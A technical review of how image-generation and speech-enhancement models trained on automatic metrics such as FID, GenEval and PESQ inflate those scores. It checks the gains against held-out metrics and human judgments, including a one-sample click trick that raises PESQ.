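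Training did not use ConvNeXt-v2, yet its ratio fell well below 1, which suggests that a held-out metric can still be misleading. The ratio fell almost as far, to 0.62, when pMF-H trained on Inception alone. Like Inception, this ConvNeXt-v2 model learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so the two probably miss some of the same flaws. DINOv2 and CLIP are more useful checks here, and both ratios fell by at least half but stayed well above 1.

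### Gains that carry over

Yang and colleagues also trained copies of pMF-B in different feature spaces. None of these runs used CLIP, so the CLIP ratio can serve as a held-out metric for all of them.

| Space used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | Six-space average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
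| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception cut FID by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on the three newer spaces made FID worse and the CLIP ratio much better. Yang and colleagues judged that all the trained models made better images than the base model, and that the newer spaces gave objects a better structure than Inception did. A developer who went by FID would have rejected the models trained on the newer spaces. SigLIP2's result is slightly weaker evidence because SigLIP2 and CLIP both learned from captioned images. MAE did not, and training on it still lowered the CLIP ratio by 43%.

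Distances in newer feature spaces can also become uninformative. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, trained a generator on DINOv2 alone until its distance was 1.01 times that of real photographs. They used a different formula for the distance. The generated lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but the typewriters still had implausible keys.

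### Gains that do not carry over

Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to turn JiT, which normally takes 50 steps per image, into a one-step generator. Training on Inception alone lowered the FID of its smallest version, JiT-B, from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised its six-space average from 15.65 to 22.48. Training on Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 together lowered the average to 5.53.

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked JiT-B as it trained on Fréchet distance in Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. They call this Fréchet hacking, and it appeared well before the end of a full run, which lasts 125,000 steps in their experiments. A developer who trained until FID stopped improving would have continued after the CLIP ratio began to worsen.

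They also showed that FID can improve without any change to the generator. They optimized a single noise pattern and added it to every image pMF-B produced. The noise was plainly visible and spoiled the images, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Replacing pMF-B with pMF-L, which has 3.5 times as many parameters, lowers FID only to 2.72.

Yang and colleagues had deliberately produced a similar failure. They optimized Inception-based scores at 100 times the normal learning rate, which makes each update to the model much larger. FID improved to 2.09. The Inception Score, which rewards varied images that Inception classifies with confidence, reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. The images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and in this case the six-space average reflected the damage by rising to 50.66.

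Poor results after long training can come from instability rather than hacking. When Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B for longer on Inception, MAE and SigLIP2, its FID worsened from 1.00 to 1.71 and its six-space average from 5.53 to 7.70. The average over the three untrained spaces rose only from 8.45 to 8.63. The scores used in training deteriorated most, which suggests that training was unstable, not that the model had learned to exploit them.

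### When training uses half the score

To see how much generators also improve in other feature spaces, Gao and colleagues report a separate average for ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP. Their method, AdvFD, adds a feature space that changes during training. It starts as a copy of Inception, and training alternates between adjusting this copy to increase the distance between real and generated images and adjusting the generator to reduce it. If the generator exploits a blind spot in the copy, later adjustments may therefore remove it. The features must also be rescaled, because doubling every feature would quadruple the distance without revealing any new fault in the images.

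*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, MGFlow, which fits several normal distributions to the features instead of one. Its best version does not minimize a Fréchet distance. pMF-H was trained with all three methods on Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 features. In the table below, the averages for those three spaces can be calculated from the other two columns.

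| pMF-H | Three trained spaces | Three untrained spaces | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.65 | 6.09 | 6.87 |
| FD-loss | 1.09 | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| AdvFD | 0.98 | 2.50 | 1.74 |
| MGFlow | 1.02 | 1.88 | 1.45 |

In the three feature spaces used in training, all three models score about as well as real photographs. Nearly all the differences between them come from the three spaces not used in training. The six-space average still ranks the models sensibly, but only because it includes those unused spaces, and including the other three makes each model look closer to real photographs. When training uses some of the spaces in a multi-space score, results for the rest should be reported in a separate column. MGFlow's FID of about 1.1 is worse than FD-loss's 0.77, but both are below the 1.68 of real photographs, so this difference is no reason to prefer FD-loss.

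Gao and colleagues tried four weights for their extra term on JiT-B and adopted the one with the best average over the untrained spaces, so those spaces are no longer entirely held out. That choice can't explain the whole improvement, since all four weights beat FD-loss.

Feng and colleagues went further and used 14 feature spaces, ten for training and four held out. Their score replaces the Fréchet distance with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the features along many random directions and so measures more than averages and covariances. They argue that an improvement on this score rules out reward hacking, because training used a different formula. Changing the formula helps detect a model that has matched only the averages and covariances, but not a fault that the networks' features fail to register. Ten of the 14 networks used in evaluation were also used in training.

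Starting from the FD-loss version of pMF-H, their method lowered the average over all 14 spaces from 2.05 to 1.30. The average fell by 0.88 in the ten trained spaces, from 2.08 to 1.20, and by 0.44 in the four held-out spaces, from 1.98 to 1.54. When FD-loss was applied to pMF-H, the drop in the untrained spaces was also about half as large as in the trained ones. These results suggest that an average dominated by trained spaces can greatly overstate the improvement. However, the ratios don't measure how much of the gain is real, because the untrained networks may have the same blind spots as the trained ones.

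### What people preferred

Feng and colleagues used PickScore in place of human raters. Their model's images scored higher than those of its FD-loss starting point in 71.2% of matched pairs. But they also scored higher than real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons, so PickScore can hardly be measuring realism. Feng and colleagues also chose the reference images for a separate text-to-image model partly with PickScore and GenEval, then reported gains on both, so both are trained-on metrics in that experiment. Gao and colleagues showed sample images but reported no human ratings.

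Yang and colleagues asked people to compare images to find out whether the six-space average was just a broader score that a model could still exploit. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 valid votes. In each trial, a participant saw two grids of nine unselected images from the same ImageNet category and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or declared a tie. The researchers hid the models' names and randomized which grid appeared on the left. A tie counted as half a vote for each grid.

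One set of trials compared three trained generators with their own base models, using the same initial noise for both. People preferred the trained version in all three cases. The other set compared generators with real validation photographs. The trained pMF-H did best of the generators, but people still chose the photographs more often. This result agrees with its six-space average of 1.89, which ranks it behind real photographs, and not with its FID of 0.77, which ranks it ahead of them.

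If the votes were spread evenly, each of the six comparisons got about 490 of them, enough to detect a clear preference. But 17 people are a small panel, and people who see nine images at a time can hardly tell whether a generator has lost variety. All the trained models in the study used Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 together, and none used Inception alone, so the claim that newer feature spaces produce better-looking images than Inception still depends on the researchers' own inspection of samples.

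## Checking image generators trained on GenEval with new prompts and human labels

A Fréchet distance doesn't measure whether an individual image matches its prompt, so developers who care about that train on metrics that score each image separately. Hong and colleagues tested how training on one such metric affects others. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small image generator, on one reward at a time for up to about 3,000 steps while tracking eight metrics. The rewards were the preference model HPS, the object detector GroundingDINO, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

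| Reward | Metrics that rose | Metrics that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | GroundingDINO, ORM | Vivid, oversaturated colours |
| GroundingDINO | GroundingDINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |

The other three metrics (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise steadily in any run. In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with GroundingDINO gave smaller, steadier gains, but the images still looked oversaturated.

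All the trained models drew malformed objects: bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, a human body with a bear's head. The rewards did little to discourage this. On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of sound and flawed images, HPS was right 53% of the time, little better than chance, and the aesthetic score was right only 42% of the time. GroundingDINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it still detects a bent racket as a racket. DeQA, the picture-quality model whose scores fell when Flow-GRPO ran without its KL penalty, was right 51% of the time, so a steady DeQA score is not evidence that a model draws sound objects.

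Preference rewards can also lead a model to add things nobody requested. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture from a model trained for 500 steps on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS. The prompt described a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The model added a person, and the picture still got a high HPSv3 score.

It is less clear that training made Janus-Pro worse overall. On WISE, where a language model grades the images, all the trained versions beat the base model on consistency, realism and aesthetic appeal. For the version trained on GroundingDINO, the aesthetic grade rose from 0.379 to 0.440, although the aesthetic score had fallen during training. Hong and colleagues also built an artifact detector, and its scores did not meaningfully improve in any of these runs. Training failed to remove the artifacts, but a small generator may have drawn many of them from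 the start. To settle the question, people would need to judge images from before and after training without knowing which is which.

### The test of Flow-GRPO

Bhatnagar collected such judgments for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the public Flow-GRPO model that Liu and colleagues had trained on GenEval. The 398 test prompts were not in the training set. Of these, 258 combine objects that GenEval's detector can recognize in harder ways than GenEval does, such as "three books and four bottles" or a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The other 140 use everyday objects for which the detector has no category, such as a crown or a pretzel. Of the 398 prompts, 79 specify a position.

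Two automatic judges scored the images. The detector judge applies GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, a detector not used in the training, but it keeps GenEval's colour check, including the same CLIP model. The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about each object, number, colour and position. Bhatnagar's main measure counts an image as correct only if both judges pass it.

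Three labellers who were not authors made 6,371 labels. For each image they marked a list of statements as true or false ("the laptop is green", "the laptop is left of the pizza"), and an image was correct only if every statement was true. They did not know which model had made each image. One of them tried to guess the model for 48 images and was right 20 times, so the blinding seems to have worked. In the first round of checks, the two who did most of the labelling agreed on 98 of 100 images.

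Bhatnagar settled on a plan before generating any test image. It contained one main test but not the main human checks. Bhatnagar added the first human check after the two judges had disagreed, and wrote separate plans for the second and third before anyone labelled their images.

### One image before and after training

By the two judges together, a single image from the base model is correct for 41.2% of the prompts, and a single image from the trained model for 68.0%. The human figures for the same comparison come from the third check, in which people labelled one random image per prompt from each model:

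| Judged by | Prompts | Base model | Trained model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both automatic judges | All 398 | 41.2% | 68.0% | 26.8 |
| People | All 398 | 58.0% | 79.1% | 21.1 |
| People | 79 with a position | 26.6% | 92.4% | 65.8 |
| People | 319 without a position | 65.8% | 75.9% | 10.1 |

An earlier set of human labels, on 80 of the prompts, gave a similar gain, from 57.5% to 76.3%.

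The training plainly worked, since people judged the trained model correct on 84 more prompts than the base model. The judges overstated the gain because they rejected a larger share of the base model's correct images. On the 80 prompts labelled first, they passed 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 78% of the base model's. The size of the overstatement is uncertain because, with one image per prompt, chance could move the human-labelled gain by up to about six points either way, as much as the difference between the judges' gain of 26.8 points and the human-labelled gain of 21.1.

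The new prompts are harder, so these gains are not directly comparable with the rise of 0.32 that Liu and colleagues reported on GenEval. The 258 prompts with known objects allow a closer comparison, because the GenEval reward can score them too. Bhatnagar measured the change in the log-odds of a correct image, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of correct images. The log-odds rose by 2.23 when scored by the reward and by 1.90 when scored by the two judges, so about 85% of the gain also appeared in the judges' scores. Some of that agreement may come from the colour check that the reward and the judges share.

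Bhatnagar also found that Flow-GRPO's training code swaps red and blue in the images it passes to GenEval's detector. The library that runs the detector takes colour channels in the order blue, green, red, but the code supplies them as red, green, blue. On GenEval's own prompts, the base model scores 0.651 and the trained model 0.933 with the swap, compared with 0.680 and 0.935 with the official code. The swap lowered the base model's score by about three points and barely changed the trained model's, so correcting it removes about a tenth of the measured gain.

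The trained skill extends to objects the reward could not recognise. On the 140 prompts with new objects, the share of images that both judges marked correct rose from 67.1% to 92.8%, almost the same percentage-point gain as on the known objects. A model that had only learned to draw the detector's 80 categories in ways the detector accepts would not have improved this much.

### Models with the same GenEval score

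GenEval scores are a poor guide to which trained model does best on the new prompts. The Flow-GRPO model trained without a KL penalty also reached 0.95 on GenEval. On Bhatnagar's prompts, both judges rated it correct 58.1% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the model trained with the penalty on the same set of random seeds. It therefore gained about 17 points over the base model rather than 27. It kept most of its advantage on positions and did worse than the penalized model mainly on the other prompts, where it scored 54.2% against 66.1%.

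The DiffusionNFT model, trained on GenEval and four other rewards, scores 0.94 on GenEval and 63.5% on the new prompts. Another group's Flow-GRPO run scored 69.6% on the new prompts, about the same as the first run. Nobody has labelled the images from these other models by hand, and the run without the penalty may have differed in other ways, such as its length. Still, a ten-point difference between two models with the same GenEval score is a good reason to test on new prompts, even with automatic judges.

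### One trained image against the best of 16

The gain over a single image from the base model measures what training changed. Bhatnagar mainly wanted to know how much of that change one could get without training, by sampling 16 images from the base model and having a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, pick the best. InternVL3.5-8B was asked only whether each image showed the prompt.

In the test fixed in advance, both judges marked the picked image correct for 58.8% of the prompts, 9.3 points below the result for one image from the trained model. The gap was nearly the same with the detector judge alone, but the picked images were two points ahead with the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar then had people label one picked image and one image from the trained model for every prompt, and ran the judges on the same 796 images.

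| Judged by | Best of 16 | Trained model | Lead of trained model, in points | Correct images passed (best of 16 / trained) | Wrong images passed (best of 16 / trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 | – | – |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

The trained model scores 75.9% under human labels here and 79.1% in the earlier table because the two checks used different random images. Its lead under human labels is 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.3. The second check, on a new draw of images, found a lead of 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 11.1.

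Selection therefore recovered a good part of the gain from training. People accepted 58.0% of single base images and 70.4% of the picked ones, a rise of about 12 points, compared with 21 for training. Training adds 5.5 points beyond this particular way of selecting, and a better picker can shrink that lead. In the second check, where a picker with 38 billion parameters chose the images, the lead in human labels was only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

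### Why the two judges were wrong in opposite directions

The last two columns of the table account for both errors. If people accept a share $h$ of a model's images, and a judge passes a share $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, the judge's score for that model is

$$s = h\,t + (1-h)\,f$$

A judge that is too strict or too lenient can still compare two models fairly if $t$ and $f$ are the same for both. For the detector judge, $t$ is 78.9% for the picked images and 89.7% for the trained model's images. The picked images score $0.704 \times 0.789 + 0.296 \times 0.136$, or about 59.6%. If the judge had passed 89.7% of the correct images in this set, the set would have scored 67.2%, and the trained model's lead would have been about three points instead of almost eleven.

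The vision-language judge recognised correct images equally well for both models, but it passed 34.7% of the incorrect picked images and only 18.8% of the incorrect images from the trained model. If it had passed 18.8% of the incorrect images in both cases, the picked images would have scored 72.4%, and the trained model would have led by about four points.

Most of the detector judge's error comes from colours. On the 167 prompts that mention a colour, it passed 81.8% of the trained model's correct images but only 60.7% of the correct picked images. On the remaining prompts the difference was under five points. The bias could come from the CLIP model that the judge shares with the reward, so Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, which other researchers had trained. On the colour prompts, the judge then passed 88.1% and 67.5% respectively, so the bias was almost as large as before. It shrank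 more in the second check, from 23.1 to 12.6 points.

A judge that shares no model with the reward can still favour the trained images because it checks colours in the same way, by finding an object and then naming its colour. Bhatnagar suggests that training may have taught the model to produce colours that are easy to identify this way, but did not test this. Object size does not explain the result, since larger objects are easier to detect and the trained model draws smaller ones.

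The bias was largest for the reward itself. On the 258 prompts with known objects, these were the trained model's leads over the best of 16, in points:

| Judged by | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Detector judge | 11.2 | 9.3 |
| Official GenEval code | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GenEval reward, as in the training code | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| Vision-language judge | −1.9 | −7.0 |

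The lead measured by the reward was more than twice the lead in the human labels. A developer who compared the two methods on the reward would have overrated training by much more than one who used a separate detector, although the detector also overstated the lead.

The vision-language judge had a different problem. Another vision-language model had chosen each picked image over 15 alternatives, so the wrong ones tend to have faults that such models miss, such as a mouse lying in a bowl when the prompt asked for another arrangement. Using a judge from another family or a larger judge did not solve this. Idefics3-8B, which is from another family, passed 32.2% of the wrong picked images, and a version of the original judge with four times as many parameters passed 33.1%. Both passed far fewer of the trained model's wrong images.

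This second error should matter less when comparing one image from before training with one from after, because no picker has selected the base images. It matters a great deal for best-of-N methods, where Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected images by hand.

### Positions and other prompts

Position prompts make up a fifth of the test but account for 52 of the 84 additional prompts whose images people judged correct after training. People judged the images correct for 26.6% of position prompts before training and 92.4% after. These rates are close to the 0.24 and 0.99 that Liu and colleagues reported on GenEval, although most of the new position prompts also require unusual colours. The gain on position prompts, the most striking part of the reported improvement, is therefore mostly real.

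Extra samples from the base model do not make up for it. In one part of the third check, a labeller looked at up to eight base images for each prompt and stopped at the first correct one. These are the shares of prompts for which a correct image turned up:

| Images per prompt | With a position | Without a position | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from the base model | 26.6% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
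| 3 from the base model | 36.7% | 76.2% | 68.3% |
| 8 from the base model | 51.9% | 85.9% | 79.1% |
| 1 from the trained model | 92.4% | 75.9% | 79.1% |

For the other prompts, three images from the base model are enough to match one from the trained model. Over all prompts, the two models are level at eight images, but the trained model would be ahead with a larger share of position prompts and behind with a smaller one.

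Training helped little on prompts that ask for counts of two kinds of object, such as books and bottles. People judged the trained model correct on only 18.3% of these prompts, and the best of 16 correct on 36.7%. Training may have helped little because Flow-GRPO's training prompts never ask for counts of more than one kind of object.

The base model almost never produces some arrangements. When each model had up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model missed, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model missed. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Eight of the 10 it still missed specify an object's position.

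Another experiment suggests that training changed how the model lays out a picture. These generators start from random noise and refine it in 40 steps, settling the coarse structure first. On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar let the trained model do the first 8 steps and the base model the remaining 32. This kept 89% of the gain as measured by the two automatic judges, while the reverse order kept 30%. If the model had only learned surface details that raise a detector's score, the pattern would probably have been the opposite.

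### Limits of the study

The human results cover one base model and one trained version of it. Bhatnagar also tested a different generator, FLUX.1-dev, and a public version of it trained on GenEval with Flow-GRPO. By both judges, the share of correct images rose from 46.0% for the base model to 70.3% for the trained version, but no person has labelled those images.

The 21-point gain was measured only on short template sentences that keep GenEval's wording, which may favour the trained model. Bhatnagar cites other researchers who found that GenEval-trained Flow-GRPO models lose accuracy when the prompts are reworded and do poorly on more complex spatial relations.

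Two researchers made nearly all the labels in the three checks, and most images have only one label. The checks are not independent, because they reuse the same prompts and draw from the same stored images. The search through eight base images is the weakest part. The labellers finished it a day after its planned deadline. If they sometimes passed a wrong image by mistake, the base model had up to eight chances to benefit and the trained model had one. That bias would make the base model look too good, so it cannot explain the trained model's lead on positions.

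The labellers judged only whether an image matched its prompt, so the evidence on picture quality comes from automatic scores. The aesthetic score was about 5.4 out of 10 for both models, and PickScore rose slightly, from 23.06 to 23.31. These results cannot rule out malformed objects, because the aesthetic score misjudged Hong and colleagues' artifact pairs. Variety declined, with the estimated number of clearly different pictures among 32 images for one prompt falling from 4.3 for the base model to 3.1 for the trained one.

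### GenEval's accuracy since 2023

When GenEval appeared, it was a reasonable substitute for human judgment, matching annotators almost as often as they matched each other. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, it matched them 91% of the time. But Ghosh and colleagues measured this agreement on images from two generators of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and on existing images retrieved from a large web collection.

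Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight generators. Three annotators looked at each image and answered one question about the match with the prompt and another about quality, so that an ugly but correct picture would not count as wrong. These are the results for six of the eight:

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
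| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

Qwen-Image scores six points higher than Gemini on GenEval, but people rate Gemini slightly higher. Errors of this size make the two- or three-point improvements usually claimed on GenEval hard to interpret.

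Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that the metric stays the same while the images it scores change. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them. It correctly identified the table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one from Bagel, a 2025 generator, a bench.

Drift affects a before-and-after comparison when it lowers one score more than the other. The base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, was not among the eight generators, but two closely related models were, and GenEval's scores for them were 5.4 and 7.4 points too low. A similar error would put the base model's human score on GenEval's own prompts at about 0.69, compared with the 0.63 GenEval gave it. If people also accepted 95% of the trained model's images, the gain would be about 26 points, not 32. This estimate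 is rough because neither study had people judge the trained model on those 553 prompts. But Bhatnagar's labels support the direction of the error. On the known-object prompts, the official GenEval code passed 83.8% of the trained model's correct images and 70.4% of the correct picked images from the base model.

Recent image generators also have little room left to improve on GenEval. When a language model first expanded the prompts with more detail, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from four recent generators. GenEval's scores for the same images ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%, so most of the gap between those scores and 100% was the metric's own error.

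Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts that each combine 3 to 10 requirements. Half of its 40 objects are outside COCO, and it adds materials, patterns and actions such as chasing. The best result by human judgement was 35.8%. To score an image automatically, Qwen3-VL answers one question per requirement. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the right answer for requirement $i$, the score for a prompt with $n$ requirements is the geometric mean

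$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

so one clear failure pulls the whole score down. Given one correct and one wrong image, this method, called Soft-TIFA, scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time. Its averages are still too generous: Gemini got 44.6%, compared with 31.0% from people.

The new metric may drift too. Kamath and colleagues tried three generations of Qwen judges with VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt. Each judge agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less well on newer ones. Splitting the prompt into separate questions reduced the decline, but the researchers expect that larger changes in the images could bring it back.

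Developers have already begun to optimize for checks that resemble GenEval 2. *EPIC* describes a method that splits each prompt into requirements, tests every image against them, and edits or redraws it, up to a limit of 32 model runs. This raised the Soft-TIFA score of an unchanged generator from 34.2% to 71.5%. Detectors and other separate tools do much of the testing, but Qwen3-VL-32B can override them on some requirements, and it belongs to the same family as the model that computes the score. Ordinary best-of-32 selection, with a model from another family choosing the image, reached only 41.6%. Some of that difference surely comes from editing, which can repair faults that selection can only avoid. People would need to look at the final images to judge how much comes from testing with a model related to the one that computes the score.

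## Checking speech enhancement trained on PESQ by listening

A speech enhancement system tries to remove background noise from recorded speech. To test one, developers add recorded noise to clean speech and compare the system's output with the clean original. The usual metric for this comparison is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), and many developers also train on it. Researchers at the University of Hamburg ran listening tests in 2024 and 2026 to find out whether people can hear the resulting gains.

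### How PESQ works

PESQ predicts the average rating, from 1 to 5, that listeners would give a recording. It first matches the loudness and timing of the processed recording to those of the clean one. It then converts both into an approximation of what the ear perceives, measures the differences and maps them onto the rating scale.

The International Telecommunication Union standardized PESQ in 2001 for telephone networks and withdrew it in 2018 in favour of its successor, POLQA. *Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) reports that a Google Scholar search finds over 4,600 results from 2024 for PESQ and just over 100 for POLQA, and attributes the difference mainly to the free availability of PESQ programs. Aalto University's *Objective quality evaluation* warns that PESQ can be unreliable for enhancement systems that process the sound's spectrum, as all the Hamburg systems do.

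PESQ is a reasonable metric for systems that were not trained on it. Torcoli and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.73 with listeners' ratings in two tests of enhanced speech. In another test, which included a system optimized on PESQ, the correlation was only 0.28. They also found that two versions of PESQ can differ by as much as 1.3 points on the same recording, so a reported gain is meaningful only if both scores come from the same version.

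### Two ways to train on PESQ

Some steps in the original PESQ program are not differentiable, so developers cannot use it directly as a loss. They can instead write a differentiable version. Martín-Doñas, Gomez and colleagues derived an early loss function from PESQ, and the Hamburg researchers used a later package called torch-pesq, which skips the timing step and simplifies the loudness step. Its scores are usually close to the official ones, but they differ a good deal for some recordings.

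The alternative is to train a second network, $D$, to imitate PESQ. $D$ receives the spectrogram of the clean speech $x$ and that of the enhanced speech $\hat{x}$, and learns to output the real PESQ score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The enhancement model then minimizes

$$L_{\text{metric}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(D(x,\hat{x})-1)^2\right]$$

which pushes its outputs towards the highest score that $D$ can give. Both networks train at the same time, so $D$ keeps learning from the enhancement model's latest outputs. This works for any metric, because $D$ only needs to see its scores.

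Either way, the reward approximates PESQ, so a model can exploit the approximation's errors as well as those of PESQ itself.

### Training on PESQ alone

To see how far this can go, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network with different losses. A plain baseline minimized the squared difference between its output and the clean waveform. The "PESQetarian" was trained only to maximize torch-pesq. These are their scores on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard test set of 824 noisy recordings:

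| Metric | Noisy recordings | Plain baseline | PESQetarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| DNSMOS | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| SI-SDR (decibels) | 8.4 | 18.8 | −19.8 |
| ESTOI | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

DNSMOS is a network trained on human ratings that needs no clean reference. SI-SDR compares the strength of the speech with that of all remaining noise and distortion, and ESTOI estimates how intelligible the speech is. The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, yet it scored worse than the unprocessed recordings on every other metric except ESTOI.

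Ten audio experts then rated ten clips from 0 to 100, without knowing which version they were hearing. They rated the PESQetarian worst, below the noisy recording, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts. They rated the plain baseline highest of the trained models. The word error rate from an automatic speech recognizer had barely changed, so it would have been a poor substitute for the listeners.

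In another experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues adjusted the audio of six noisy recordings directly, without a network, to maximize torch-pesq. The clean recording would have been an ideal solution, since PESQ measures the difference from it. Instead, the optimization produced audio with distortions and louder noise than before. The average official PESQ score reached 3.76, well below the torch-pesq average of 4.40, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. For some recordings, the official PESQ score eventually fell while the torch-pesq score was still rising.

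### How one altered sample raises the score

The researchers also trained a model to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as bad as possible, to expose weaknesses in the metric. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then tried the click without any model. Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples, 16,000 per second in these recordings, and they replaced only the first sample of every noisy file with the number 666. This raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have been fourth place on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

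The trick exploits PESQ's loudness-matching step. PESQ estimates a recording's power from the sum of its squared samples, which one huge value can dominate. Suppose a four-second clip has 64,000 samples whose squares average 0.01, for a total of 640. Changing one sample to 666 adds about 443,600, making the estimated power almost 700 times too high. This error causes PESQ to severely underestimate the noise in the rest of the recording. PESQ doesn't penalize the click because it fades each short segment in from zero before analysing it, which multiplies the first sample by zero.

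De Oliveira and colleagues made torch-pesq almost immune to the click by estimating power from the 85th percentile of the squared samples. The modified version still had a correlation of 0.973 with official PESQ on the test set. But this change would not have stopped the PESQetarian, which raised its score in a different way.

### PESQ as one loss term among several

Developers rarely train on PESQ alone and more often add it to losses that keep the output close to the clean speech. *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025), for example, uses SI-SDR this way to limit unnatural distortions. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues tested whether PESQ helps when combined with such losses in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (September 2026). They chose two published systems, one for each way of training on PESQ.

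The first system, SB-SGMSE+, turns noisy speech into clean speech over several steps. Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann (2024), in *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement*, trained it with the loss

$$L = \|F-x_0\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\hat{x}-x\|_1 - \alpha_P\,\text{PESQ}(\hat{x},x)$$

where $F$ is the network's estimate of the clean spectrogram $x_0$, and $\hat{x}$ and $x$ are the corresponding waveforms. The weight $\alpha_P$ determines how much PESQ matters. Richter and colleagues reported that the PESQ term improved perceptual quality, but they gave no listening results. The 2026 study, which shares two authors with theirs, compared their public models with weights of 0, 0.0005 (medium) and 0.001 (high).

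The other system, SEMamba, comes from *An Investigation of Incorporating Mamba for Speech Enhancement* (Chao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). It combines several losses with the imitation network $D$. The Hamburg researchers trained it once with the metric term and once without.

They tested both systems on VoiceBank-DEMAND, which matches the training data, and on 886 recordings from EARS-WHAM, which is harder and doesn't match it. In the tables, SCOREQ and DistillMOS are networks that predict human ratings without a clean reference, and word accuracy comes from the QuartzNet speech recognizer. Higher is better for all metrics.

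| SB-SGMSE+ | Matched: no PESQ | Matched: medium | Matched: high | Mismatched: no PESQ | Mismatched: medium | Mismatched: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| POLQA | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 | 2.98 | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| SCOREQ | 4.34 | 4.39 | 4.27 | 3.12 | 3.17 | 2.82 |
| DistillMOS | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 4.11 | 3.79 |
| SI-SDR (decibels) | 19.4 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
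| Word accuracy | 93.7% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 68.0% |

| SEMamba | Matched: no metric term | Matched: metric term | Mismatched: no metric term | Mismatched: metric term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 3.35 | 3.42 | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| POLQA | 4.44 | 4.43 | 3.26 | 3.14 |
| SCOREQ | 4.42 | 4.41 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| DistillMOS | 3.91 | 3.90 | 3.77 | 3.82 |
| SI-SDR (decibels) | 20.1 | 19.7 | 12.1 | 10.0 |

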